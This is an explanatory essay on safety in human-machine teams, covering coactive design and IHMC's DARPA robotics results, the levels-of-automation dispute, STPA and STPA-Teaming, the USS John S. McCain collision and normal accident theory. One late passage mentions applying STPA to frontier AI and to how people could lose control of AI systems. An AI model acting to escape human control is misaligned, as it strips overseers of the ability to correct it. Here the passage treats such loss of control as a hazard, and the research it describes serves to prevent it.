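Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning. Directability means each party can influence what the other does, whether by command, suggestion or well-timed warning.

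The robot in Terrence Fong's 2001 doctoral thesis shows how a designer can turn these properties into requirements. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable. A person could make it more reliable by answering questions such as "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?"

Observability requires the robot to send a picture, because a person cannot judge an obstacle without seeing it. Predictability requires that the person can count on the robot to ask when it is uncertain, before it proceeds. Directability requires that the person's answer change what the robot does next. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed an image and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself, so it used human help when available but did not depend on it.

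In Fong's design, help goes only from the person to the robot. Johnson and colleagues extend the model so that the machine can also help the person at any stage, including noticing, planning and acting. The machine needs to observe the person to do this. Johnson and Vera give the example of a phone, which becomes much more useful once it has its owner's position and direction of travel.

The designer aims to provide enough of each property to support the chosen relationships. More is not always better, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. In this account, a system is fit when it provides that support, and vulnerable where one party relies on another without adequate means to see, predict or influence what the other does.

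A 2007 field study by Kristen Stubbs, Pamela Hinds and David Wettergreen offers some outside support for the framework. They studied scientists who worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, were unsure why it made certain decisions, and had no authority over some of its actions. Johnson and colleagues match these problems to observability, predictability and directability respectively. Stubbs and her co-authors did not use those terms, so they were not trying to confirm the framework. However, Johnson and colleagues made the match afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a prediction.

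Johnson and Vera add that people use these properties to judge how far to trust a machine. They say many machines have "invisible incompetence", because users get no sign of where the machines' abilities end. A person who can see a machine struggling and can quickly limit what it does has less reason to trust it blindly or avoid it.

Engineers may have to change how the machine does its job to provide such support. The first Roomba robot vacuums bumped around a room at random and made no map, so a better screen could not have shown their owners one. The later Roomba 980 builds a map and plans a route, so its owner can see which areas are clean and how long the job will take, and can schedule the next one.

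### Analysing a task step by step

Johnson and colleagues turn these ideas into a design method that uses a chart called an interdependence analysis table. The designer splits a task into steps and lists the capacities each step requires. The designer then lists the possible team arrangements, in which one party performs the step and the others support it, and gives each party a colour whose meaning depends on that party's role.

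| Colour | Party performing the step | Party supporting the step |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can supply capacity that the performer lacks |
| Red | Has no capacity to do it | Cannot help |

Their main example comes from a simulated disaster in which a humanoid robot has to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and open a valve. A remote operator sees only what the robot's sensors send, over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The table below applies the colours to four steps in picking up the hose, following Johnson and colleagues' description.

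| Step | Robot | Operator | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance while walking | Has to do this alone | Red as supporter, because of the delay | Make the walking software very reliable |
| Recognise the hose | Red | Green | Let the operator show the robot where the hose is |
| Position the hand | Yellow | Yellow | Let either one do it, with help from the other |
| Verify the grasp | Red | Green, given a clear view | Give the operator a view that the hand does not block |

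Walking and verifying the grasp are brittle because each has only one path to success. If the robot loses its balance, the operator cannot steady it, and if the operator cannot see the hand properly, nobody knows whether the hand is holding the hose. Positioning the hand has several paths to success. If the robot positions its hand correctly 80% of the time and the operator can correct three-quarters of its failures, together they succeed 95% of the time. The gain would be smaller if both made errors because of the same poor image.

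The analysis also saved Johnson and colleagues the effort of writing software to recognise the hose, which the operator could do easily and more reliably. Instead, they gave the operator a virtual hose to drag into position on a 3D model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back.

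They designed a virtual arm in the same way. The operator moved it to the desired position before the robot acted, and it turned red if the real arm could not reach that position. This made the real arm's limits observable and its next movement predictable. Using the virtual arm was also much easier than controlling each joint separately.

### Evidence from Blocks World and the Virtual Robotics Challenge

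Coactive design implies that making a machine more autonomous can fail to help a team, or even harm it, if designers do not support the ways its members still rely on each other. Before the hose task, Johnson and colleagues had studied this problem in Blocks World for Teams, a simulated game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. A software player that acts on its own needs fewer instructions, but its human partner may lose track of what it is doing and go looking for the same block. In their 2014 paper, they cite this work as experimental evidence that design choices can affect performance, but they give no figures for it and rely mainly on a competition.

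DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. Of 126 initial entrants, 26 teams in eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated Atlas robot in three tasks: crossing rough ground, connecting a hose and opening a valve, and driving a car. Each task had five versions, whose details DARPA withheld beforehand, and teams had 30 minutes per attempt. DARPA ranked teams by the tasks they completed, their speed and how little data they sent. It restricted bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions.

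Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich competed with a team from their own organisation, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). The team accepted a bandwidth penalty so that the operator could work closely with the robot, and it won. These are the results of the top four teams, with higher scores being better for bandwidth and time:

| Team | Points out of 60 | Falls | Bandwidth score | Time score |
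|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 | 95 | 13,813 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 | 99 | 13,545 |
| MIT | 34 | 20 | 77 | 6,829 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 | 98 | 16,171 |

IHMC's robot fell as often as the runner-up's, but IHMC won by 13 points. Johnson and colleagues attribute the margin to the team's ability to recover. In one driving attempt, the car left the road and had to back away from a building. The automatic method of selecting reverse failed because a jolt had moved the robot, but the operator could see the problem and engaged reverse another way.

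In the hose task, IHMC first tried to automate the grasp by replaying a recorded sequence of movements, or script. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and writing another. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

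During the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts in each of its five hose attempts. Half of the scripts ran without intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check them and corrected them seven times. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time. If any failure had ended the attempt, and each script had had the same, independent chance of failing, only about one attempt in six would have got through all ten scripts.

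Rarely used control methods also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm and 1% by controlling individual joints, but three of the five attempts would have failed without joint control. In this account, a team adapts mainly by switching between methods, and the operator could do so only because the designers had kept both available.

The competition shows that close cooperation between a robot and an operator can work under the same difficult conditions that every team faced. How much of IHMC's victory came from coactive design is unclear, because the team may also have had better programmers or more skilled operators, and it put much effort into its walking software. Johnson and colleagues, who report the results, invented the method and belonged to the winning team. They concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the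 method.

The competition also did not compare teamwork with full autonomy, since every team had a remote operator. MIT, for example, designed its software for the next phase around an operator who worked with a motion planner. A better test would give the same operators the same robot with and without the virtual arm, and compare their results. Comparing the successive versions of the grasping script comes closer to this, because the team and the task stayed the same. However, Johnson and colleagues do not report how often the earlier versions failed.

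IHMC's later results make luck a less likely explanation. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team finished first or second in all three phases of the wider challenge. Other groups also made cooperation central. *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks* (Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues, 2015) describes a system for the challenge's valve-turning task that let a team of operators and a humanoid robot trade control even when the connection between them was unreliable.

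### The dispute over levels of automation

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argue in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that scales of automation levels are a poor basis for designing teams. Many designers begin by choosing a level from such a scale, often a simplified version of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

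One of their objections is that a higher level does not always give the machine more power, because a computer that filters the options may influence a decision more than one that chooses from options everyone can see. "Autonomy" also has two meanings, the ability to work without help and freedom from outside control. A machine that can do a whole task but acts only on command is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second, which the label "semi-autonomous" obscures.

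A machine's level of autonomy also depends on how broadly the designer defines the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. For example, a car that can follow a road but cannot deal with traffic is fully autonomous if its task is to follow an empty road, but only partly autonomous if its task is to drive.

The most practical objection for a designer is that a level of automation gives little guidance about what to build. Suppose an engineer lets a computer select an action without waiting for a person's request. The scale shows only that the system has moved up, while an analysis of interdependence shows that the person has lost a chance to direct the computer and may no longer see the other options. One level also requires the computer to inform the person early enough for them to stop it. This implies that the person is watching while the computer works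 and has a way to intervene, but Sheridan and Verplank's list of functions does not include a stop command.

Some of this criticism applies more to later users of the scale than to its inventors. Sheridan and Verplank's original table ran to three pages, with arrows linking what the person did to what the computer did. They meant the table to describe a single step in a decision. They also expected more capable computers to increase the need for good interaction with people. Sheridan later remarked that others had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

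Defenders of the scales have also revised them. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so a system could have a high level for analysis and a low one for action. They suggested evaluating designs by how well people performed with them. Johnson and colleagues accept that measuring human performance is useful, but object that the revision still leaves out how the four functions depend on each other. They also doubt that the levels add more than a label to the measurements.

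The engineer David Kaber proposed widening the models to include teamwork and trust. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning welcome this but question the data behind predictions based on levels of automation. They cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed that large amounts of data on human performance were available and had been adjusted to the conditions of each new design.

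Coactive design has this problem too. Its yellow rating covers both a robot that succeeds 99% of the time and one that succeeds 60% of the time, although the second needs far more help. Someone still has to measure how reliable each party is, and a team that overrates its robot will leave out support the robot needs. The interdependence table helps by linking these judgments to particular steps and partners, so a designer can check them.

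The two approaches can coexist. Johnson and Vera include levels of automation in their framework as descriptions of how a team may divide its work.

### The costs of supporting reliance

Supporting interdependence takes attention. In an average hose attempt, IHMC's operator changed the 3D view 34 times, paused scripts nine times and corrected them seven times. Attempts were limited to 30 minutes, so the operator took at least one of these actions every 36 seconds on average, in addition to the ordinary work of operating the robot. That was reasonable for a person in charge of one robot, but Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote agent on duty, and an agent could not give them all such close attention.

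The last of Klein and his co-authors' ten challenges was controlling the costs of joint activity. Johnson and colleagues do not directly address it, but they say their analysis helps designers concentrate on the relationships most likely to improve performance. The colours show only whether a party can help, so the designer also needs to know how long the help takes, what else the helper has to do and what happens if the help is wrong.

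People can give a machine wrong help even when the system has all three properties. In the Austin school bus incident, the remote agent could see the scene and the software sent its question as intended, but the agent's wrong answer influenced the car. A person can misdirect a machine through the same link used to correct it, so designers need to analyse the hazards of shared control as well as the opportunities for help.

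These drawbacks are a reason to be selective about support, but removing support can also cause problems. The Department of Defense found that its investments in autonomy raised operating costs, which Johnson and Vera connect to machines that need more people, training and expertise because they work poorly with others. How often people use a link is also a poor guide to its value. If a designer had removed IHMC's individual joint controls because operators hardly used them, three attempts at the hose task would have failed.

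Optional links carry less risk than required ones if the machine can manage safely without an answer. Fong's robot carried on when nobody replied, but it then had to rely on its own judgment, whose limits were the reason it had asked for help. Whether it is safer to wait or carry on depends on the situation. A slow robot can usually wait beside a rock, but a car waiting at an intersection may block an ambulance.

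### From robots to AI assistants

Johnson and Vera extend the approach to artificial intelligence. They define "teaming intelligence" as the knowledge, skills and strategies a machine needs to manage interdependence, and divide it into four parts. The first two are knowledge of the current state of the work and knowledge of the team's structure. The third is the skills to observe, predict and direct, and the fourth is a strategy for using them, such as knowing when an interruption is worthwhile. They stress that design choices limit what the team can do later. For example, if engineers never connected a warning to the planning software, the warning cannot change the plan, however urgent it becomes.

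Some of Johnson and Vera's 2019 assessment of AI is now out of date. They rated a two-year-old child as a better teammate than the most advanced machines, partly because the child could ask questions and exchange explanations. Language models now do both routinely. They also thought Tesla's driver-assistance system was better at teamwork than Waymo's car, in which people were passive passengers, and noted that only Tesla had a commercial product. Waymo has since built a large commercial service, but its use of remote agents fits their broader claim that projects aiming at full automation end up needing human collaboration.

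Designers of AI assistants have adopted some of the same vocabulary. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a project on AI assistants in aviation, uses terms such as observability, predictability and directability, and advises designers to consider coordination as early as possible. *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* covers robots that share a workspace with people. It combines the interdependence table with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which traces how variations in one part of the work affect the others.

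*A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticises earlier design frameworks, including that of Johnson and colleagues, for relying on qualitative or static models that do not capture how coordination unfolds over time. It introduces a computer toolkit for analysing joint strategies.

The San Francisco power cut shows why timing matters. An interdependence table for one Waymo car at a dark traffic signal would probably have given the remote agent a yellow rating as supporter, because a person can make the car's judgment more reliable. That rating would have been correct for each car separately, but the table does not record how many cars are requesting help at the same time.

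## The control account: accidents from control actions that are unsafe in combination

In the control account, whether a command is safe depends on when it arrives and what the other people and machines are doing then. For example, a remote agent's confirmation helps a robotaxi at a dark junction only if it arrives quickly. Nancy Leveson of MIT built the account around a model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Engineers use a method based on STAMP, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to look for possible accidents before they occur.

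### How STAMP explains accidents

STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller is a person or machine that influences a process through commands or interventions, called control actions. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the current situation, and a control algorithm, its way of choosing what to do. Feedback updates the process model. For a driver, the process is the car's motion, the control actions include steering and braking, and the feedback includes the view of the road.

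Controllers have to keep the process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when their combined actions break a constraint. One controller may have misunderstood the situation, or two may each have taken an action that was safe only if the other did nothing.

Controllers also form a hierarchy. In their handbook on STPA, Leveson and Thomas (2018) imagine airlines that may fly at any time and by any route. Each would choose the best schedule for itself, and too many aircraft would try to land in Chicago at 5 p.m. Air traffic control, one level above the airlines, prevents this. Managers and regulators can be at even higher levels, so the model covers poor training and weak oversight as well as a pilot's wrong turn.

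On this account, people and machines are interdependent when they control a shared process, because the effect of each one's action depends on what the others do. A system is fit if its controllers can enforce the safety constraints, and vulnerable if its structure permits combinations of actions that violate them.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Older methods of hazard analysis assume that accidents begin with a failure. Engineers divide the system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. In a pressurised tank, for example, moisture can corrode and weaken the metal until the tank ruptures and throws out fragments. Engineers might trace this chain of events and then add a barrier to break it.

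Leveson and Thomas accept that this approach suits many electromechanical systems, but it assumes that parts behave the same way alone as together and that feedback between them does not matter. It also assumes that failures occur at random with some regular frequency, but software errors and human decisions do not. Even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

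One of the handbook's examples is a Tupolev aircraft that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft on the runway, would deploy only after switches detected weight on the wheels. This requirement stops pilots from using them in the air by mistake. Because the aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, the switches did not activate and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly increased engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment.

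The protection worked as its designers intended, and more power would have helped if the reversers had deployed. The pilots misunderstood the state of the aircraft, and adding power was dangerous only in combination with the software's action. More reliable switches of the same design would not have prevented the accident.

A problem caused by missing feedback can also look like a faulty part. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose when an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software rather than strengthening the pedals or punishing the pilots. They chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases cannot be used to estimate what share of accidents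 happen this way.

### The four steps of STPA

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Elias Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to a design in which one operator supervises several uncrewed aircraft. The fleet software draws up plans, and the operator approves or denies them. Earlier studies had found that one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but could supervise about 12.

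The analysis starts with losses that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable. Here, these are mission failure, death or permanent disabling injury, and lost or damaged equipment. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that the aircraft fly closer together or farther apart than the limits allow.

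The analyst next draws the control structure. The operator is at the top, above the fleet software, the flight controller on each aircraft and the aircraft's equipment. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. The analyst also records each controller's responsibilities and the information it needs.

The third step is to find unsafe control actions by considering four ways in which each command could cause a hazard. These are the results for the operator's command to approve a plan:

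| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | A plan that meets the objectives goes unapproved |
| The operator gives it | The approved plan does not meet the objectives |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator approves a good plan after it has gone out of date |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply, because approval is a single command |

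Finally, the analyst identifies causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Elias Johnson and colleagues found 130. For example, an operator might approve a plan too late because the plan became urgent after the software sent it and no alert reported the change. The software might also revise its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. Or the operator might approve a plan in time, but interference might delay the command until the plan no longer suits the mission.

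These scenarios led to 65 design recommendations, such as an alert for plans that become urgent, and 64 questions for the designers to settle. As in coactive design, the engineers then repeat the analysis on the revised design.

The same type of unsafe action occurred during the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's remote agents confirmed the cars' decisions too late. Anyone who applied STPA to those confirmations would have had to consider what happens when they come late.

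### Extending the analysis to teams

In the drone example, the software and the operator have separate jobs: the software proposes and the operator approves. Teammates who work more closely may control the same thing or pass a job back and forth. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) argue in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* that STPA needs more guidance for such cases. Kopeikin provided this guidance in STPA-Teaming, the subject of his 2024 doctoral thesis at MIT.

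STPA-Teaming describes the structure of a team along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed |
| Connectivity | Everyone connected, only neighbours connected, or no connection |
| Exchange of information | They send messages, observe each other, or can only predict |
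| Roles | Fixed in advance, changing during the work, or improvised |
| Origins | Designed together, or meeting for the first time in the field |

Kopeikin and his co-authors also define nine dynamics, or ways in which controllers interact. Three concern joint work, in which controllers may coordinate laterally, help each other complete a control loop, or align their understanding of the situation (cognitive alignment). Another three concern authority, which controllers may share, transfer to each other, or gain and lose as conditions change. The last three are changes in who supervises whom, who belongs to the team, and who can communicate with whom.

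Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in these terms. Interactions in systems not yet in service were more complex than those in systems already in use. They warn that their sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that engineers are planning closer teamwork than they have experience with. Analysing hazards in advance is therefore useful, but there are few real accidents to check the predictions against.

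### Keeping the number of combinations manageable

The analyst next looks for unsafe combinations of control actions. If two controllers have the same two actions available, each decides whether to take each action, which makes four yes-or-no choices and 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The order of events also matters, and Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings for this pair, such as one controller starting an action before the other ends a different one.

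A team of n controllers with m actions each has 2ⁿᵐ combinations of actions. Three controllers with three actions each have 512 combinations, and four controllers with four actions each have 65,536. For a large team, no one could examine every combination by hand.

The algorithm in Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* deals with this through abstraction, analysing a simplified version of the problem before adding detail. Suppose an analyst considers only whether anyone on the team takes each of three actions. There are then eight cases, however many controllers the team has. If an outcome is unsafe whenever nobody brakes, for instance, the analyst can record that once. The analyst needs to work out who does what only where the difference could matter. The algorithm also automates part of the search.

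The simplification can hide a danger if the analyst stops too soon, because "somebody acts" covers both one person acting alone and two acting at once. Two people acting at once may be unsafe even when one acting alone is safe.

### A worked example: which aircraft gives way?

Suppose a pilot's aircraft and an autonomous aircraft are approaching each other head-on at the same height. Either can give way by climbing 500 feet. They pass 500 feet apart if only one climbs, but if both do, they are at the same height again, even though either climb alone would have been safe.

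STPA-Teaming looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The table applies these to the two aircraft.

| Situation | Problem | Result | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither climbs | Gap | They stay on a collision course | A rule that says which aircraft climbs if they have not agreed in time |
| Both climb | Overlap | They meet again 500 feet higher | A rule that only one may climb |
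| The pilot is handing responsibility to the autonomous aircraft | Transfer | The pilot may stop avoiding the other aircraft before it starts avoiding hers | The pilot stays responsible until the other aircraft confirms the handover |
| Each believes that the other has authority | Mismatch | Both wait, and neither sees a reason to object | A shared display of which one has authority |

Aircraft can lose a lot of separation during a short handover. If they are approaching each other at 200 metres a second, they will be a kilometre closer after a five-second gap in responsibility.

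When the pilot and the machine each predict that the other will climb, the aircraft follow the same paths as when the pilot is distracted and the machine has not detected her, but the remedies differ. An alarm may alert a distracted pilot, but a pilot who is waiting for the other aircraft to climb may hear the alarm and keep waiting. Analysts therefore need causal scenarios as well as a list of combinations.

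The safeguards can also create new hazards. A measure meant to ensure that someone is always responsible can leave both the pilot and the autonomous aircraft responsible at once. If the aircraft accepts responsibility but its confirmation never reaches the pilot, the pilot may not give up responsibility, and both may climb.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the destroyer turned left into the tanker's path, and the two ships collided at 5:24 a.m. Ten sailors on the destroyer died and 48 were injured.

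The helmsman had been controlling both the steering and the speed. The captain ordered the crew to staff a second console, the lee helm, so that another sailor could take over the speed. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering to the lee helm during this change. The helmsman could no longer steer and thought that the steering had failed, although it remained available from the lee helm.

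The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that the crew had also "un-ganged" the throttles, so the left and right sides no longer changed speed together. The throttles stayed mismatched for more than a minute without anyone noticing. While the crew tried to regain control, sailors at after steering, a backup station, briefly turned the rudder to the left. The NTSB concluded that the apparent loss of steering, the uneven thrust and this rudder movement together brought the ship into the tanker's path.

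The NTSB did not use STAMP, but its findings fit the model. The electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts of the steering and propulsion systems played no role in the accident. A mismatch of authority arose during a transfer, when the helmsman believed he controlled the steering but the system had transferred control to a console that nobody intended to have it.

To prevent accidental transfers, the ship's computer-assisted modes required people at two stations to act before control could move. However, *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the official reports, notes that the crew usually ran the system in backup manual mode, in which any station could take control alone. The captain preferred that mode because he thought it gave more direct communication with the steering, and he said other captains did too. After the collision, the NTSB recommended that crews use the computer-assisted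 modes except in an emergency.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. According to Soule, the lee helmsman was on temporary assignment from a ship without the same bridge system, and the ship's qualification standards did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer of control. The 14 people on watch had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours. Better training might have prevented the mistake, but it would not have restored the safeguard that backup mode removed.

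The collision is better evidence for the account's explanation of accidents than for STPA's ability to find them in advance. Still, an analyst looking for unsafe transfers of control should consider whether control can shift from one station to another unintentionally.

### Results from aircraft and drone studies

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. He reports finding causal factors that a past hazard analysis of the same system had missed. The method plausibly helped, because it directs analysts to the nine dynamics. But almost any second analysis is likely to add something, and Kopeikin invented the method he was testing. In a fairer test, separate groups would analyse the same system in the same amount of time, some using STPA-Teaming and others using STPA alone.

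Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, another MIT thesis from 2024, applied STPA-Teaming to a proposed laser link between aircraft. The lasers need a clear line of sight and precise aim, so the aircraft have to coordinate as they move. Bishop identified ways the aircraft could lose contact through poor coordination, as well as through failed components or errors within a single controller. The system was still an early concept, so the results could influence its design but could not yet be compared with its performance.

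STPA-Coordination, a separate extension of STPA, examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Several of these are close to what engineers should provide under the design account, but STPA-Coordination starts from the harm that could follow if they are missing. Pennington's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach* (2024), applied the method to an autonomous "loyal wingman" that would fly alongside human pilots in combat. It identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and drew 83 design considerations from them. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) then published a paper on the method, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, in *Safety Science*.

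Norwegian defence researchers have since used STPA-Coordination with people operating real drones. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day certification course in which trainees managed up to three drones at a time. The trainees alternated between mission operator, who assigned and monitored tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

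When trainees switched roles, they sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, which delayed their work. Automatic alerts, such as those for new detections, sometimes overwhelmed them. The drones' emergency procedures worked reliably when a drone lost contact or ran low on battery, but operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue with a task. Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer displays of authority and task status, and training in more realistic scenarios.

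This study has the advantage of observing people at work, through voice recordings, system messages and instructors' debriefings, though its detailed analysis covers a single day's session. The authors say that the method was more complete than ad hoc methods could be, but they did not compare it with another method. Observers might have noticed the confusion over roles without using this method. The study also does not report whether the recommended changes made later operations safer.

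### Dependence on numbers and analysts

STPA is qualitative, so it avoids false precision by not estimating the probability of each scenario. *A System Theoretic Approach* (2021), a thesis on risk assessment in the US Department of Defense, criticises the department's risk matrix for overlooking hazards that nobody can quantify. But a team with 130 scenarios and a limited budget still has to decide which to address first. In San Francisco, STPA could have identified late answers as a hazard, but Waymo would have needed a calculation or simulation to find out how many requests its staff could handle at once.

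The results also depend on the analyst, who has to draw the control structure, decide where the system ends and imagine what could go wrong. If the analyst leaves a person or connection out of the diagram, the later steps will not include it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. These changes may make the results more consistent, but the scenarios would still miss causes involving anything left out of the diagram.

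Leveson and Thomas write that in every evaluation comparing STPA with traditional techniques, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They report that in some cases the analysts did not know an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. Such blind tests are better evidence than a count of scenarios, which can rise because an analyst divides one problem into several. However, Leveson and Thomas both develop and teach STPA, and their handbook, as a practical guide, omits most references to other work.

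Other researchers are more cautious. Adriaensen (2022) applied STAMP and two other methods to robots that share a workspace with people, and concluded that each method added something to the usual view of risk. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) examine new divisions of work between pilots and automation in electric aircraft. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, they call for relevant and reproducible research to establish that such arrangements are safe.

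### Partners that change

A control structure describes a system as its designers understand it at one time. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat consider fleets of autonomous vehicles that work with other machines. They say STPA essentially suits static, self-contained systems and cannot adequately handle the behaviour that emerges when several systems combine. This contradicts Leveson and Thomas, who recommend the method for very complex systems. STPA-Teaming answers part of the criticism because its dynamics include changes in authority, membership and connections, but an analyst can include only the changes they have thought of.

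A partner that learns is harder to model. In the two-aircraft example, suppose the autonomous aircraft learns from hundreds of encounters that pilots nearly always climb, and gradually stops climbing itself. The diagram still shows that either aircraft may give way, and every command means the same as before. But when a pilot fails to climb, neither aircraft does, a gap that did not exist when the engineers analysed the system.

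In the control account, a system adapts safely when engineers limit what the machine may learn, monitor whether its behaviour still matches the model, and repeat the analysis when it does not. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, adapt STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. They note that assuring the safety of such systems remains difficult when the changes affect safety-critical functions.

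Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that the safety frameworks published by companies building these models did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He found that STPA could identify causal factors that unstructured methods may miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to how people could lose control of AI systems, and argues that it captures hazards from interactions that studying components separately would miss. The third step of STPA is likely to be the hardest here, because a general-purpose model that writes and runs its own software does not have a fixed set of commands for an analyst to list, as a helmsman does.

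## The resilience account: tight coupling and a limited capacity to adapt

STPA depends on analysts foreseeing dangerous combinations of actions. Resilience researchers argue that nobody can foresee them all, so safety also depends on how a system copes with events nobody planned for. They study how quickly trouble spreads and how much capacity people and machines have left to deal with it.

### Normal accidents

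The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) traces such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, which lets a disturbance in one part spread quickly to others.

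At Three Mile Island, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open and let coolant escape. A control room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it closed, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Another instrument led them to think the system held too much water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Perrow wrote that the "system caused the accident, not the operators", a line quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay comparing theories of accidents.

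Small faults are common in any large plant. Perrow argued that interactive complexity lets a few of them combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling then leaves operators too little time to work out what is happening. A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A dam is tightly coupled, because a breach floods the valley within minutes, but its parts interact in few ways. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department may take months to affect another.

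Managers of a system with both properties also need central authority and strict obedience to procedures, because tight coupling leaves no time for debate, and local staff who can improvise, because interactive complexity means the procedures will not cover every situation. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare, and he concluded that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

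Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this conclusion too pessimistic. They agree that extra safety devices can add complexity, but point out that engineers have other options. For example, connectors of different shapes prevent wiring mistakes without adding anything for an operator to monitor. Engineers can also limit harm without foreseeing every accident, since a ship's lifeboats are useful whatever causes it to sink. Leveson's control account competes with Perrow's theory, but she and her co-authors draw design advice from his two properties, recommending simpler systems with more slack.

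### The reply from high-reliability organisations

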